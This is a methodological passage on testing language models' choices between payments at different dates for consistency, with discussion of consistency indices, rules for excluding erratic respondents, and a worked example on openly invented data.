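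Noise can also hide inconsistency. Qwen 3.6 27B failed the fewest tests, but its average error was the largest of the six models for both flights and hotels. The most likely reason is that its answers varied more, which makes a real disagreement harder to detect. A study should therefore publish the size of each violation with its confidence interval, since a model may pass a test only because the data are too noisy to reveal a violation.

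A researcher could adapt a method from Ford and colleagues, who did not study time preference themselves. The researcher could ask a model what sum today is worth $1,000 in a year, and separately ask what sum in a year is worth the amount it gave. Ford and colleagues also compared a direct answer with the total of several smaller steps, which is like splitting a one-year wait into months. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the two was 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16.

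### Measuring the distance from consistency

Buchanan and Foster use the probabilities of the answer labels to score six conditions from zero to one. Their experiment covers only risk, so the middle column of the table restates each condition for dated payments.

| Condition | Equivalent with dated payments | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model gives one of the permitted answers | 0.758 to 1.000 |
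| Reflexivity | Identical payments labelled A and B each get half the choices | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model usually takes a payment that is both larger and sooner | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices among three payments don't run in a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Improving one payment gradually takes the model through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third payment leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

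The scores aren't comparable with one another. Monotonicity measures only whether the model is more likely to choose the better option, so a model that picks it 51% of the time scores 1. Reflexivity is one minus the difference between the shares of choices each label receives, so the best reflexivity score, 0.836, corresponds to a 58–42 split between identical investments.

High scores on the economic conditions also don't guarantee a stable estimate. When Buchanan and Foster put the same investments into a more compact layout, the estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of 60, even though its monotonicity score was still perfect.

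In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a different measure, which applies to choosers who divide a budget among several goods and rests on a theorem by Sydney Afriat. Suppose somebody buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B. They contradict themselves if they buy B on another occasion when A would have cost less than they spent. Afriat proved that some utility function can explain a set of choices if and only if the set contains no such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of bundles.

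The critical cost efficiency index measures how close the choices are to being fully consistent. To calculate it, a study shrinks every budget by the same proportion when deciding what the chooser could have afforded, and finds the smallest reduction that removes the contradictions between choices. A score of one means no reduction is needed.

A chooser can have a high consistency index and still make perverse choices about time. Suppose 100 tokens buy $100 today, $125 in a year, or a mixture, and the chooser spends them all on today. On a second budget, 100 tokens buy $111 today or $100 in a year, and the chooser spends them all on next year. The chooser has refused to wait a year for a 25% gain but has accepted a loss for waiting just as long. The $100 in a year would have cost 80 tokens on the first budget, and the $100 today would have cost about 90 on the second. Shrinking both budgets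 by about 10% removes the contradiction, so the index is about 0.9.

Andrews ran no new experiments, and the paper's only evidence on time is GPT-3.5's near-perfect score. Researchers who ask about single payments can use isotonic regression to test directly how choices respond to the return, so the index adds little for them. The index is more useful when a model divides money between dates. Andrews recommends drawing the prices at random, because when a bundle costs exactly the whole budget, the index can equal one even if the choices contradict each other. The paper also counts inconsistencies between different wordings of a problem as violations, which suits a condition that wording shouldn't matter.

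### What researchers do with inconsistent people

Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades. Some used to exclude people whose answers fitted a discounting formula badly, judged by R², the share of variation that the formula explains. Johnson and Bickel showed in 2008 that this mixes up the quality of the answers with the discount rate itself. They proposed two rules that need no formula, which *Beyond Systematic and Unsystematic Responding* (2022) describes. Both use the sum today that a person finds equal to the later reward, measured at several delays. The rules flag a person if

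- this sum rises from one delay to the next by more than 20% of the later reward, or
- the sum at the longest delay isn't lower than the sum at the shortest by at least 10% of the later reward.

These rules test whether value falls with delay. A study has to apply them to the measured sums because the standard discount functions always fall and so can never break the first rule, as the software guide *Indentifying non-systematic discounting* explains.

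The thresholds suit people, who discount steeply, better than they suit recent language models. A perfectly consistent chooser with a ρ of 5% values $1,000 at $996 when it is a month away and $952 when it is a year away. The fall is about 4% of the reward, so this chooser would fail the second rule unless the longest delay were more than about two years and three months. A chooser who always takes the earlier payment would also fail that rule, because they value the later payment at close to zero at every delay. The first rule is lenient. A chooser would pass it even if they valued $1,000 at $700 when it is a year away and at $890 when it is five years away.

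Johnson and Bickel advised researchers to adapt the rules to their data, and said the rules could be used to describe data without excluding any. Many researchers have applied the original thresholds anyway. *Beyond Systematic and Unsystematic Responding* summarises a review of 114 experiments, which found that about 18% of data sets broke at least one rule. In a sample of about 1,200 young adults who completed two discounting tasks, only 59% met both rules in both tasks.

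Somebody who switches more than once at a single delay has no unique switching point. Researchers can drop that person or find the single switch that contradicts the fewest answers. *A randomized controlled experimental medicine study of ghrelin in value-based decision making* used the second method because it copes well with occasional inconsistencies. *A fragile effect* instead fitted an S-shaped curve at each delay and required a minimum upward slope. With a language model, that requirement would hide the absence of a rise, which is the failure the researcher most needs to see, so the study has to test for a rise before fitting the curve.

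A respondent who never switches still gives a bound on the discount rate, provided other questions show that they respond to money. Statistical methods for censored data can use this bound, so the study doesn't have to assume a switching point.

Dropping everyone who fails the checks changes the population that the result describes. In *Delay discounting violations vary by adolescent sociodemographics*, Gelino, Felton and colleagues (2026) warn that excluding unsystematic data may bias conclusions, because violations are more common in some groups of adolescents than in others. But exclusions didn't change which differences were significant in *Delay and Probability Discounting of Sexual and Monetary Outcomes*, which compared cocaine users with a control group.

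Models are unlikely to fail the checks at random. If small models fail more often, an average over the models that pass describes large models, and a comparison by size loses most of its small ones. Choosing among prompts creates another bias. If a model picks the later reward half the time whatever the return, its curve will still show no dip as the return rises in about one data set in 40. A researcher who tries 40 prompts and keeps the one with the cleanest curve can therefore expect to find a curve without dips by luck. A study should list every model and prompt it tried, report which checks each failed, if any, and give the main result with and without the exclusions where possible.

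### An invented data set, from first check to final report

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher asks a model to choose between $1,000 today and a larger sum after one month, one year or five years, with the larger sum calculated at one of five interest rates. The model answers each question 20 times, ten with each option listed first. The table shows how many times it chose to wait.

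| Delay (invented data) | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| One year | 4 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| Five years | 1 | 8 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

The model answers the three obvious questions in the first table correctly in all 60 trials, so its error rate on them is probably below 5%.

**Option order.** For the one-year wait, the model chose the later payment 29 times out of 50 when that option was listed first and 26 times when it was listed second. The counts were 33 and 32 for five years, and 22 and 19 for one month. These differences are all small enough to be due to chance, though a moderate bias could go undetected in a sample of this size.

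Both delays pass the monotonicity check. The five-year counts never fall. The one-year counts dip from 4 to 2, so isotonic regression replaces both with 3. About one in four simulated data sets would show a violation at least as large, and the later rise from 3 to 20 is far too big to be noise.

The one-month counts rise from 4 to 16 and then fall to 7. Isotonic regression fits a curve that cannot fall, so it replaces 16, 7, 6 and 8 with their average, 9.25, and leaves the 4 unchanged. Fewer than one simulated set in 100 would lie this far from its curve, so the one-month delay fails the check.

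The spike may come from one question, since all 16 choices were for the same sum, $1,004.07. Leaving that question out doesn't make the one-month data usable, because the model then never chooses to wait more than 40% of the time. The researcher therefore reports no one-month rate. Fitting software would still have returned one. An S-shaped curve with no limit on its slope gives −23% a year, and the best-fitting single step is at 40%, the top of the grid, with a reliability score of 0.61.

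The tested rates bracket the model's switching point at delays of one year and five years. At both delays, the model usually chooses the earlier payment at 2% and almost always chooses the later one at 40%. Fitting Goli and Singh's choice formula separately at each delay gives switching points of 10.0% for one year and 6.7% for five years.

To test stationarity, the researcher moves both dates of the one-year questions a year later. The model now chooses the later payment 2, 9, 17, 20 and 20 times, and the switching point falls from 10.0% to 5.9%. The difference is about three standard errors, so stationarity fails, and the 10.0% estimate applies only when the sooner payment is immediate.

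**Stake size.** With $10,000 instead of $1,000, the model chooses to wait one year 2, 4, 10, 18 and 20 times, which gives an estimated discount rate of 10.3%. The size of the payment makes no detectable difference. A fixed cost of about $40 for any delayed payment would explain the earlier results, but it would have lowered this rate to 6.3%.

The one-year and five-year rates differ by more than two standard errors, so a single ρ can't fit both. A quasi-hyperbolic function with a ρ of 5.9% and a β of 0.96 fits both and also predicts the model's 5.9% rate after the shift. It implies that the model would require about 68% a year to wait one month from today. The one-month grid stopped at 40%, so the next study should extend it to at least 100% and use several sums at each rate.

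The researcher can then report the result as follows:

| Wait from today (invented data) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One month | None: choices did not rise with the return | – |
| One year | 10.0% | 7.6% to 12.5% |
| Five years | 6.7% | 5.1% to 8.3% |

The report should also give the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature, and the counts for each question and order, and state the assumption that each dollar is worth the same as the last. The intervals reflect only the variation among repeated answers to the same questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the one-year interval would widen to 6–14%, and the difference between the one-year and five-year rates would no longer be significant.
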